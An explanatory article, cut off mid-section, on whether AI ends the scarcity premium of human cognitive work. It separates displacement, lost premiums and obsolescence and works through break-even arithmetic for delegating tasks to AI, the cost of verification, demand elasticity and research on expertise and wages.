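# Whether AI is ending the economic scarcity of human thinking, and why that differs from making it obsolete

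## Three claims about human thinking and AI

Cognitive work is paid work that mainly produces thinking, such as analysis, writing, code, advice and decisions. It usually pays better than other work, and economists attribute much of the difference to scarcity, because training a lawyer or an engineer takes years and few people finish. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft contracts, write software and analyse company accounts for a small fraction of what a professional charges. Some economists and investors expect particular jobs to disappear, some expect human thinking in general to lose its high price, and a few speak of human intelligence becoming obsolete.

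CitriniResearch, a small investment research firm, brought the argument from scarcity to a wide public in February 2026 with *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an essay written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic crisis. Going by Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), this self-published fiction may have helped push share prices down that week. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* argues that human intelligence "has been the scarce input" throughout modern economic history. People could build more capital and swap one natural resource for another, but nobody could copy at scale the ability to analyse, decide, create, persuade and coordinate, so human intelligence earned a premium. In the memo's 2028, that premium is shrinking because machines have become a competent substitute in a growing range of tasks.

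The unwinding happens only in the fiction. In the closing lines, the authors return to February 2026, speak for themselves, and say only that the premium "will narrow". How much that amounts to depends on what "scarce" means, and writers on AI use the word in two senses.

### What scarcity means

Adam Smith observed, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Thoughts on the Diamond-Water Paradox* (2013), that nothing is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal. Economists explained this gap between usefulness and price in the late nineteenth century by looking at the margin, meaning the value of one more unit. The political scientist Steven Rhoads explains on Econlib that nearly everyone would sooner live without diamonds than without water, but that nearly everyone would also rather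 win a diamond than another bucket of water. A household's first water of the month is worth an enormous amount to it and the last is worth very little, and the price reflects the value of the last.

Wages work the same way. In a note to Rhoads's article, the economist David Henderson asks why air-conditioner repairers earn more than child-care workers, whose work probably matters more in total. Repair pay rises when too few people can do repairs at the going wage, and child-care pay falls when too many people want child-care jobs. So a society could depend on human judgement as completely as it depends on water and still pay little for another hour of judgement.

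In the strict sense, a thing is scarce if another unit of it is still worth paying for. Almost everything in a shop is scarce in this sense, unlike air in an open field. *AI and the Economy* (2026) starts from this sense of scarcity, in which human wants are practically unlimited but resources are not. It predicts that analysis, design and prediction will have a very low marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), while land, energy and human time stay limited. That marginal cost will still be above zero because machine thinking requires chips and electricity.

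In the looser sense, a thing is scarce if it earns a scarcity premium, which is extra pay that exists because few people can supply it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, models a small economy with six coders. Buyers want far more software than six people can write, and each coder earns 1.49, in units where running one copy of an AI model costs 1. A coder who stayed out of production would get 0.25, so the premium is 1.24. It lasts because the supply of human coders is fixed. Firms can copy an AI model for the cost of the compute (the computing capacity it runs on), so copying gradually eliminates such premiums.

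If it eliminated this one, coding skill would no longer be scarce in the looser sense, but a coder's time would still be scarce in the strict sense because it would still be worth 0.25 to somebody.

CitriniResearch's memo shifts from one sense of scarcity to the other. It compares an AI agent that costs $200 a month with a product manager paid $180,000 a year, a ratio of 1 to 75. In the memo's story the manager's premium disappears, but the AI's work still has a price, so it is still scarce in the strict sense. The memo later says that the scarce input "became abundant", which suggests something free, like air. Moving from "the premium is shrinking" to "thinking is no longer scarce" to "human thinking is worthless" changes the claim twice without adding evidence.

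### Displacement, the end of scarcity, obsolescence

Displacement means that employers stop hiring people, or hire fewer, for particular kinds of cognitive work because machines do it. Bookkeeping after the arrival of spreadsheet software is a familiar case. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* counts about a million bookkeepers lost and about 1.5 million financial analysts gained. Evidence for displacement would be a fall in hiring or headcount in at least one named occupation, at the firms or in the years where machines took over. The work must also still be getting done, since a company that stops producing a report nobody reads has not replaced its author. Other causes, such as high interest rates, have to be ruled out too.

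The claim that scarcity is ending is about price: machine thinking becomes so cheap and plentiful that human thinking in general no longer commands a premium, though everyone might still have a job. Something like this happened to inventory clerks on a small scale. *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by Autor and Thompson of MIT in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), reports that over roughly four decades the clerks' wages fell by 13% while their number grew by 175%. Scanners and stock-keeping systems had taken over the calculations that once needed training, so many more people could do the rest of the job.

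That is only one occupation, and the general claim needs the same thing to happen across law, accounting, engineering, medicine and other fields, without new pay premiums appearing elsewhere. The figures to watch are the pay gap between skilled thinkers and everyone else, and the extra earnings from a degree or long training. A count of jobs could miss the change entirely. According to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), the workers who remain may be no fewer than before and still be less scarce, and scarcity holds up their pay.

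Obsolescence is the claim that human intelligence adds nothing, in paid work or outside it. Chess comes closest to an example. Autor and Thompson recount that teams of a person and a chess program ("centaurs") briefly beat both the best people and the best programs. Then the programs improved and the human partner stopped helping. Even in chess, human intelligence is obsolete only for choosing the strongest move, since people still play the game and pay to watch others play it.

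Evidence that human thinking is obsolete would have to resemble the chess result, in which the machine alone does as well as the machine together with any person. The same would have to be true in every activity, including those without a price, such as raising a child or deciding what one wants. A single lasting exception would refute the claim, and no finite set of tests could prove it, though repeated failures to find anything people still add would make it more believable.

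### What implies what

Obsolescence implies the end of scarcity. If human thinking added nothing anywhere, nobody would have a reason to pay for another hour of it. Obsolescence also implies displacement, because employers would have no reason to keep paying people to think once they realized it added nothing.

Something can be useful without being scarce. People die within minutes without air, yet nobody outdoors pays for it. Human thinking could likewise remain useful to whoever does it while its price falls, because everyone can get an equivalent for almost nothing. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* applies the point to AI's products: a diagnosis can become far cheaper and still help the patient just as much. The paper also separates the market value of human labour from the worth of human beings, and treats confusing the two as a category error. This second distinction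 doesn't show that human thinking remains useful, since someone could accept it, believe that every person has equal dignity, and still think that human intelligence has nothing left to contribute.

Displacement implies neither of the other two claims. Autor and Thompson compare the inventory clerks with accounting clerks, whose employment fell by 32% over the same decades while their wages rose by 39%. Software had removed the simpler part of the work, and the smaller number of people who could do the rest became more valuable. So employment can fall while pay rises, or rise while pay falls, and a finding about one does not settle the other. Displacement is also much the easiest of the three claims to establish, because it requires only that employers in one place have handed one kind of work to machines. Reports of layoffs in a single profession support that claim but provide almost no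 evidence about the other two.

### Substitutes, complements and the whole economy

A machine lowers the value of a person's thinking if it is a substitute, which does the work in the person's place, and raises it if it is a complement, which makes the person's remaining work more valuable.

Imas and colleagues' artificial economy shows how large the second effect can be. Each coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing. A firm needs both skills, and its competence is the harmonic mean of its two average scores, which gives more weight to the lower one. For coders alone this is 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. If six writers with the opposite scores are added, a balanced team averages 5 in each skill and its competence is 5. Each coder's pay then rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although no coder has become better at coding.

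The paper's numbers can be extended to a case it doesn't consider, an AI model with exactly a writer's skills that firms can copy for 1 apiece. Human writers' pay would fall from 4.13 to 1, the cost of the compute, because no firm would pay them more than that. This is still four times what they would get by staying at home. A coder in a balanced team of three coders and three AI writers would earn a little over 7. The same AI would therefore be a substitute for writers and a complement to coders.

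The last two people in the example are coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing and would come last in any test of individual skill. Each would earn 0.70 working alone, but earns 2.41 in a firm, where they make it easier for everyone else to work together. In the model, teams of people with complementary skills can outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person. A test that pits one person against one machine measures individual skill, but not what that person adds to an organisation.

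Comparative advantage is another reason why being worse than a machine need not make someone useless. A party has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less by doing it. A surgeon who types faster than anyone else in the hospital may still employ a typist, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Similarly, AI could be better than people at everything, yet too valuable in some uses to divert to others, as long as compute is limited. People would then still have work to do, but it might not pay well, and how low the pay could go is a quantitative question.

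Adding up what firms save by replacing workers with software doesn't show how much work the whole economy loses, because it leaves out most of what happens after the workers are replaced. A firm that replaces ten analysts with software saves ten salaries. That money goes into lower prices, which leave customers with more to spend, or into profits, which the owners spend or invest, and some of that spending creates jobs. Meanwhile, the ten analysts look for other work and may push down pay where they find it.

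Economists call the underlying mistake the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so whatever machines do is lost to people. The name goes back to an 1891 article by David Schloss about workers' dislike of piece-work. Past changes in employment contradict this assumption. a16z points out that farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% in 2017, and the rest did not stay unemployed. Autor and Thompson add that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. They also warn against a "lump of expertise" fallacy, the belief that there is only so much new skill for people to master.

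But people who invoke the fallacy tend to overstate what it settles. Recognizing it shows that the amount of work is not fixed, but not who will do the new work. CitriniResearch argues in its memo that every earlier wave of new jobs needed people to fill them, whereas AI keeps improving at the very tasks that displaced workers would move to. So even unlimited demand for thinking need not mean unlimited demand for human thinking. On the other hand, new work has gone to people for two centuries, and complements and comparative advantages could keep some of it with them. Autor and Thompson, who reject both fallacies, still expect new expertise to benefit mostly different people from those who lose out, and think it may not arrive fast enough to make up for the losses. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the trading firm Citadel Securities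 dismissed CitriniResearch's memo as ignorant of macroeconomic fundamentals. That criticism applies to the memo's account of a slump, but thinking could still lose its premium in a growing economy.

### Who holds which claim

Autor and Thompson think an end to labour scarcity is possible but not close, and that other things, such as seafront property and social status, would still be scarce afterwards. The investors at a16z, whose funds hold stakes in technology companies and who stand to profit if AI sells, write that "the price of cognition is collapsing" but deny that people are becoming obsolete. CitriniResearch mixes the two ideas in a memo that refers to "layoffs due to human obsolescence" beginning in early 2026.

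By the definitions above, the layoffs in that memo are displacement followed by a loss of premium. A senior product manager in the memo loses her $180,000 job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber at $45,000. Others in the memo's 2028 still coordinate AI systems at the highest level or use their taste to direct them. There are fewer such jobs and the pay is worse, but people are still paid for their judgement.

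## When it pays to give a thinking task to a machine

Displacement begins with a choice about a single task. An analyst can write a report, or an AI system can try first and the analyst can check the result. Let h be the cost of having a person write the report, c the cost of running the AI, and v the checking cost, for the human time needed to find out whether the output is usable. The output is usable with probability q. When it isn't, the analyst writes the report after all, and the employer pays h on top of c and v.

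An attempt costs c + v every time, and a failed attempt, which happens with probability 1 − q, adds h. Trying the AI first is therefore cheaper on average when

c + v + (1 − q)h < h, which simplifies to c + v < q·h.

The left side is the price of an attempt, and the right side is the human cost that an attempt saves on average.

Suppose the report takes an hour of the analyst's time at $60, the AI run costs $3, and checking takes a quarter of an hour, or $15. The break-even value of q is 18 ÷ 60 = 0.30. If the system succeeds on 40 of 100 reports, the employer pays $300 for the AI, $1,500 for checking and $3,600 for rewriting the 60 failures. The total is $5,400 instead of $6,000, and the analysts work 85 hours instead of 100, even though the system fails more often than it succeeds.

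These dollar figures are illustrative, but *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, uses the same rule to estimate savings. On average, an expert's time cost $361 to do a task and $86 to review an AI's attempt, while running the AI cost less than a dollar. The break-even success rate on those averages is about 24%. In the paper's calculation, a model that beat the human expert 29.1% of the time saved money, while one that did so 12.5% of the time lost money. Beating the expert is a harsher standard than being usable. When other experts re-examined work on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but not as good as the expert's.

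An employer can also let the AI try again after a failure. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, repeating until something usable comes out costs (c + v) ÷ q on average, which is $45 for the system that succeeds four times in ten. The break-even stays at 0.30, but the saving per report rises from $6 to $15, and the analyst only checks reports. Failures probably aren't independent in practice, since a system that misreads a set of accounts once may well misread it again, and this would reduce the saving. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people also correct their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing, which would increase it.

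### Errors that slip through

Suppose the checker misses 10% of bad reports instead of catching them all, and each missed one costs the firm $1,000, perhaps because a client acts on a wrong number. A bad report then costs 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $154 on average, and trying the AI first pays only if 18 + 154(1 − q) < 60. The break-even success rate rises from 0.30 to about 0.73. The system that succeeds four times in ten would cost $110 a report, nearly twice as much as the analyst.

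This version of the calculation favours the person because it assumes the analyst makes no mistakes. If the analyst also made a $1,000 mistake in three reports out of a hundred, a human report would cost $90 on average and the break-even would fall to about 0.60. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out both the cost of catastrophic mistakes and the chance that the human's work is bad too. Their experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing efforts as catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In medicine or law, leaving out catastrophic mistakes could therefore easily matter more than leaving out bad human work.

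The harder a checker looks, the fewer errors get through. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this with a worker who chooses how much work to delegate and how much effort to spend checking it. For any given level of checking, the worker's gain is proportional to the amount delegated, so a worker who gains anything by delegating does best to delegate everything. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore switch a task from fully manual to fully delegated.

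The person who decides whether to give a task to AI may not be the one who bears the consequences of mistakes. In the default example of Huang and colleagues, the AI gets the task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker cannot spot the AI's errors and the task takes three units of effort, their formulas show that handing it over unchecked raises the worker's net benefit from 1.5 to 3.1 but lowers the employer's from 6.6 to 4.9. The less reliable AI ends up doing the task because that saves the worker effort.

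### Adequate work at a lower total cost

To displace a person from a task, a machine therefore needs only to produce adequate output often enough, at a lower total cost to whoever decides. It doesn't need general intelligence or to be better than the person it replaces. A system could take over this task from the analyst even if it were hopeless at every other part of the job.

Economists have worked with a similar rule for decades. In their task-based approach, producing anything means completing many separate tasks, and each task goes to people or machines depending on which is cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2019) distinguish a displacement effect, in which automation takes tasks away from people, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In their framework, automation always reduces the labour share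 (the part of income that pays for work) and may reduce demand for workers even while it raises productivity. New tasks always raise both the labour share and demand for workers. In a later survey of the empirical research, Restrepo found wide support for the displacement effect, with studies tending to agree on its direction.

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) give a rule for AI in almost the same form as the inequality above. A firm gives a task to AI when compute, human review and expected correction together cost less than the time a person would need to produce output of the same acceptable quality. Both economists work with micro1, an AI company.

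The saving does not have to be large for the rule to apply. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are just good enough to replace workers but barely raise productivity "so-so technologies". Acemoglu's example, in a 2020 World Economic Forum article, is the supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the scanning instead of a paid cashier. Like any automation, such machines displace workers, but they save too little to give firms a reason to hire or to pay more elsewhere.

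The analyst's task shows how this can happen with AI. With q at 0.32, just above the break-even of 0.30, a report costs $58.80 instead of $60. Human time per report falls by 7%, which saves $4.20 in wages, but compute costs $3. Only $1.20 remains to lower prices or raise profits. A system with q at 0.9 would cut the cost of a report to $24. An employer would adopt either system, but the second would save thirty times as much money to spend on something else.

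Because the rule compares costs, it also helps predict where AI will take over work first. According to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, the pressure on prices is strongest for standardised work that is cheap to review and that buyers accept if it is good enough. It is weaker where errors have serious consequences, where only a specialist can judge the result, or where the law requires a responsible human. Routine product descriptions are an example of the first kind of work, and surgical plans of the second.

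A task that a machine can do is therefore not always worth automating. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost firms to automate visual tasks, such as inspecting images. If each firm had to develop its own system, the tasks worth automating would account for only about 11% of the pay for this work. The share rises sharply when one supplier serves the whole economy and spreads the development cost over many customers, which is how companies sell today's general-purpose models.

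### Checking as the scarce input

Making the AI cheaper has little effect on the analyst's break-even. If the $3 run became free, the break-even would fall only from 0.30 to 0.25, because the check would still cost $15. Halving the checking cost instead would bring it down to 0.175. Esposito and Zhang measure review in human hours. By that measure, if checking the output takes as long as doing the task, using AI saves nothing, however cheap compute becomes.

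*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this asymmetry. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people in all areas.) The cost of automating a task falls as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends on an expert's pay and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to become apparent. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, finds certain errors within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may not become apparent for years. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the human capacity to verify, rather than intelligence, now limits growth. They expect pay to move towards people who can check machine output and are willing to answer for it.

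They also expect firms to use unchecked machine output, because the firm keeps the saving while other people bear much of the risk. In the analyst example, suppose q is 0.6 and a missed error still does $1,000 of damage. A firm that pays for all the damage would leave the report to the analyst at $60, since using AI costs about $80 with checking and $403 without. If the firm pays only $100 of the damage and its clients absorb the rest, using AI costs it about $44 with checking and $43 without, so it drops both the analyst and the check. The total cost, including the clients' share, is still $403 a report.

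One software company provides some evidence of what firms do when they produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. More code went in without human review, as the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and automated review spread from about 19% to about 84%.

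This is the shift that Catalini and colleagues describe, but the damage they fear did not appear in the company's records. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to a surge of bug fixes in the following two weeks, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures would miss slower harm, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. They also studied only one company, which had no limits on its AI budget and pushed unusually hard for the tools to be used.

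If AI could also do the checking, the shortage might disappear. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed developers, found no support for the idea that AI reviewers remove the difficulty of a growing review load. The result is a correlation, and interviews suggested that teams turn to AI review because they are overloaded. Catalini and colleagues worry more generally that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, so its approval can create unjustified confidence. They also argue that people learn to check by doing junior work, so automating that work shrinks the future supply of checkers.

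The claim that verification will stay scarce is somewhat circular. In their model, once a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes a fixed set of tests, it stops counting as verification and becomes a task machines can do. Verification is then, by definition, whatever checking machines cannot yet do. So their argument gives good reason to expect checking to be a bottleneck at any given time, but not that the bottleneck will always be large enough to employ many people.

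*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that AI systems now produce competent-looking judgement at almost no cost, for example when they rank job applicants or write peer reviews. It concludes that verification, legitimacy and proof of where something came from are now scarce instead. This contradicts a common view among economists, that AI lowers the price of prediction and leaves human judgement as the expensive part. Legitimacy differs from the other two because a better machine doesn't automatically supply it. A court ruling, for example, binds people partly because a court made it.

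### Why displacement is easier to test

An employer can measure every quantity in the inequality. Payroll gives h, the AI supplier's invoice gives c, timesheets give v, and a trial on a few dozen real tasks gives a rough value for q. Missed errors are harder to count because some surface late and some never do, but warranty claims and complaints give a partial count. If q is below the break-even value, or if people still work as many hours as before, the machine has not displaced anyone from that task at that price, which counts against the claim.

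No such trial could settle whether human thinking is obsolete, because that claim also covers tasks nobody has invented yet. Autor and Thompson note that American statistical agencies did not recognise the job of web designer before 1990 or data scientist before 2018. A test in 1985 of every occupation on the official list would have missed both. Successful trials are a reason to expect more successes, but they cover only tasks that somebody thought to test. This contrast between the two claims is an inference from their definitions, not a finding in the literature on automation.

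Autor and Thompson write that countries might reach a crisis "well before AI makes all human labor obsolete". Labour receives roughly 60% of the value produced in industrialised economies. They think a steep fall in that share within a decade or two could bring down democratic politics even while people still had work, because democracies treat workers as contributors with a right to make claims on society and tend to treat everyone else as dependants. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, the share could fall this way if many tasks became slightly cheaper to automate than to give to people, and too few new tasks appeared to make up for them. Autor and Thompson present the crisis as plausible but don't estimate how far the labour share would have to drop to cause it.

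### Objections

Every technology displaces somebody, and a single task at a single firm is enough to make that true of AI. The claim becomes informative when it includes how many tasks lie above the break-even and how much paid time they take up. Autor and Thompson give a reason to expect these figures to be larger than they were for earlier software. Programmers used to have to spell out every step, which protected work that people do well without being able to explain how. Systems that learn from examples don't need the steps, so they can attempt tasks that older software could not do. Precedent isn't reassuring either. Factories wiped out handloom weavers and frame knitters soon after 1815, and Autor and Thompson write that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising.

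A low threshold also doesn't mean fast adoption. Before the first report comes out, a firm has to connect the AI to its data, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. If this costs $30,000, the system that saves $6 a report pays for itself after 5,000 reports, and a small firm may never write that many. A study by He and colleagues looked at about as favourable a case as one could find, and the company still needed ten months to get close to its target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and by about half after months of use. In older parts of the code, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

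The speed of adoption also affects how many hours of work are lost. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, an efficiency gain that arrives all at once cuts hired hours by 4.6%, because existing products need time to expand and new ones need time to reach the market. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only 0.25%, and they recover after about seven years. So the objection is correct, and it limits what the inequality can show. When a task lies above the break-even, somebody has a reason to hand it to a machine, but this counts as displacement only if an employer then hires fewer people.

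Rising use might also raise the price of compute until people become cheaper again, as Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* argues. By the inequality, c could triple from $3 to $9 before the analyst became cheaper than a system that succeeds four times in ten. For a system that succeeds nine times in ten, c could rise thirteenfold, to $39. Higher compute prices would therefore first return to people the tasks where AI is only slightly cheaper, along with those that need a lot of compute, and would have little effect on tasks that AI does well and cheaply.

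In a GeekWire column, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls the compute ceiling a "speed bump". The price of AI output per token, the small chunk of text that suppliers bill by, has been falling roughly tenfold a year. The cost of a whole task falls more slowly because newer models use more tokens on each request. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and the rental prices of AI chips have moved in opposite directions in 2026.

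Heavy users can also spend more on machines than on people. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026), Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro says that compute costs his team far more than its employees do. His team does deep-learning research, so much of the bill may pay for experiments that no employee could do by hand. A later note, Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations*, argues that the relevant figure is the cost of completing a useful unit of work, not the price of a token. In the analyst's case, that cost is (c + v) ÷ q, and most of it comes from checking.

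If AI keeps improving, more and more tasks will cross the break-even point, and displacement begins to look like an early stage of obsolescence. If every output were certain to be usable, checking would be pointless and the inequality would reduce to c < h. People would keep only the tasks they could do for less than the cost of compute.

Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that most tasks will be fully automated. The cost of accuracy rises steeply near perfection, so a firm often does best to stop at a good system and have people handle the rest. They argue that this arrangement can be permanent. However, their measurements come from computer vision, and their own results weaken the argument at large scale. When one supplier serves everyone, the systems worth building handle the large majority of the task. The cost of accuracy may also fall faster than they assume.

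So the inequality doesn't rule out that AI could improve until it pays to give it every task that exists today. Human thinking would be obsolete only if, in addition, people never again found a new task in which their thinking helps, and their thinking added nothing outside paid work. Neither condition follows from a falling c or a rising q. The timing also matters. Someone who starts a five-year professional training in 2026 needs to know which tasks will still pay in 2031, and a forecast that all of them will eventually go to machines doesn't tell them that.

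## What partial automation does to jobs and pay

A machine can take over most of a task and still leave the people who did it with more work than before. With an AI system that succeeds on nine reports in ten, the analyst's report costs $24 instead of $60. It takes 0.35 hours of human time instead of one, because the analyst spends a quarter of an hour checking every report and an hour rewriting one in ten. The analysts' total hours fall by 65% if customers buy as many reports as before, but grow if the lower price brings in enough new orders.

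### How much more people buy

The number of new orders depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose the price falls as much as the cost, to 1/2.5 of its old level, and the elasticity e is the same at every price. Purchases then multiply by 2.5^e and human hours by 0.35 × 2.5^e, so hours return to their old level when e is about 1.15.

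| Demand elasticity | Reports sold (100 before) | Human hours (100 before) | Hours spent rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | 55 | 16 |
| 1 | 250 | 88 | 25 |
| 1.15 | 287 | 100 | 29 |
| 2 | 625 | 219 | 63 |

The break-even elasticity is above 1 because some of the money now pays for compute. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend as much on reports as before, but $3 of every $24 goes to compute, so hours fall by an eighth. Most of the remaining hours are spent checking. Writing hours would recover only at an elasticity of about 2.5, which matters for someone who is good at writing reports but bad at checking them. The calculation also assumes that the firm passes on the whole saving. If it kept the price at $60, it would sell no more reports than before, and the 65% loss would remain.

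*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post by Imas, one of the economists who wrote *Organizing Intelligence*, gives a starker example. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If buyers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. The opposite happened with coal. When steam engines began to use it more efficiently, so many new uses became worthwhile that consumption soared, an effect known as Jevons' paradox. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, also says the effect on jobs depends on whether demand expands. Past sales are a poor guide to whether it will, since few professional services have ever become 60% cheaper within a few years.

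In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems compete for whole jobs. It has 300 people and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. People find openings slowly, while each AI system without a position applies to five firms every period. A firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant and adds a position when doing so would be profitable. It dismisses a person if an AI replacement would save more over twelve periods than the dismissal costs. Fofanah ran each version 30 times, with and without AI.

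In Fofanah's model, AI that cost 70% of the human wage raised unemployment less when demand was more elastic. The increase was 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, 4.1 at 2, 0.7 at 4 and 0.3 at 8, the last too small to distinguish from zero. AI filled about a third of the jobs in every case, but where demand was elastic, firms put it into new positions and kept their workers. When Fofanah stopped firms from adding positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points, so at an elasticity of 2 the growth of firms prevented about five-sixths of the increase.

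People lose work in this market at an elasticity of 2, even though the same elasticity more than doubled the analysts' hours. The results differ because an analyst has to check every extra report, whereas Fofanah's AI workers fill positions alone, so people gain from growth only if they win some of the new positions.

Unemployment also rose less when AI was cheaper, by 4.1 points compared with 9.2 when AI cost as much as a person. At the higher price, firms dismissed nobody, but they grew less, and AI filled many of the openings because it applied in every period and never waited for better pay. The hiring rules probably explain this result more than the price does, since a real firm has little reason to use a machine that costs as much as a person and may need checking.

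The simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent and which assumption drives the outcome, but not how large displacement will be, because Fofanah chose the numbers for illustration rather than measuring them in a real market. Wages in the model are also fixed, so people can lose a job but can't take a pay cut to keep it.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Pay depends on how many people can do the parts of a job that aren't automated. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), the research article behind their essay on the two kinds of clerk, models this with two main assumptions. People differ in expertise, and each person can do every task up to their own level and none above it. Each job is also a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the ones that aren't automated.

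If a machine takes over the hardest part of a job, people who could not do that part now qualify. As they enter the job, employment grows and pay falls. If a machine takes over the easy parts instead, no one new qualifies. Those who can do the hard part spend more of the day on it, produce more and earn more.

Accounting and inventory clerks fit this pattern. In 1980, American inventory clerks earned $14.30 an hour in inflation-adjusted dollars, and accounting clerks earned $13.07. Software then automated the hard part of the inventory clerks' work and the easy part of the accounting clerks' work. By 2018, accounting clerks earned $18.17 and inventory clerks $12.43. Over the same years, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

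Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, using vocabulary rather than pay or schooling to measure expertise. People use specialised words to avoid long explanations, so a task probably requires specialised knowledge if its description contains words that are rare in general and concentrated in one subject. "Luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts for less because it appears in law, medicine and journalism.

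Autor and Thompson scored the task descriptions in US government occupation guides from 1977 and 2018 and averaged the scores for each occupation. They then sorted the tasks into those that had disappeared, stayed or arrived, with the help of software that compares the meanings of sentences. The measure underrates work that ordinary words can describe, such as a physicist's testing of materials, and overrates old-fashioned words such as "mop". The researchers partly corrected for this with a list of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know.

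Occupations one standard deviation (a standard unit of spread) higher in expertise paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. Where an occupation's tasks came to require more expertise over those years, pay rose by about 18% per standard deviation, and where they came to require less, pay fell. Employment moved in the opposite direction, falling about 5% for each tenth of a standard deviation increase in expertise. Separately, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs.

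The pattern is consistent, but changes in expertise alone account for only about 3.5% of the variation in wage growth between occupations and 2.3% of the variation in employment growth.

The employment half of the argument also has a weakness. In the model, the hardest remaining task determines who can enter an occupation, but the data measure the average difficulty of its tasks. Removing easy tasks raises the average without changing the hardest one, so it isn't obvious why this should keep anyone out. Autor and Thompson themselves mention another possible reason for the loss of accounting clerks' jobs: more productive clerks may have met all the demand. Their model excludes this by assuming a demand elasticity above 1.

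Four occupations, including telephone operators and lathe operators, fit the model badly. It assumes that some simple human part of a job always remains, but automation and foreign trade took away almost all of the work in these four. Autor and Thompson also predicted each occupation's change in expertise from the routine tasks it had in 1977. Wages followed the prediction with or without the four exceptions, but the employment effect was statistically clear only without them.

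The same task can be easy in one job and expert work in another, so one tool can raise one person's pay and lower another's. Autor and Thompson apply this to programmers. When AI takes over standard code and routine debugging, senior engineers can concentrate on design, and their pay should rise. Writing working code is the most expert thing a junior engineer does, so entry-level pay should fall when AI does it, while more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill may enter the field.

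The prediction of more entrants is the less certain one, because it requires a junior job to survive in some simpler form. Firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a senior engineer working with AI might take over whatever is left of the junior's work. Payroll records on young workers can help distinguish these outcomes, because demand for junior skills weakens in both but the number of juniors falls in only one.

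If a profession stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of experienced people. Autor and Thompson expect other ways of gaining experience to appear, as medical residencies and flight simulators did, because experienced people would be valuable enough to justify the cost of training them.

### Bottlenecks

Tasks in the same job also affect each other's value. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which one badly done task ruins the whole output, as a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. Workers divide a fixed amount of time among their tasks, so automating one leaves more time for the rest.

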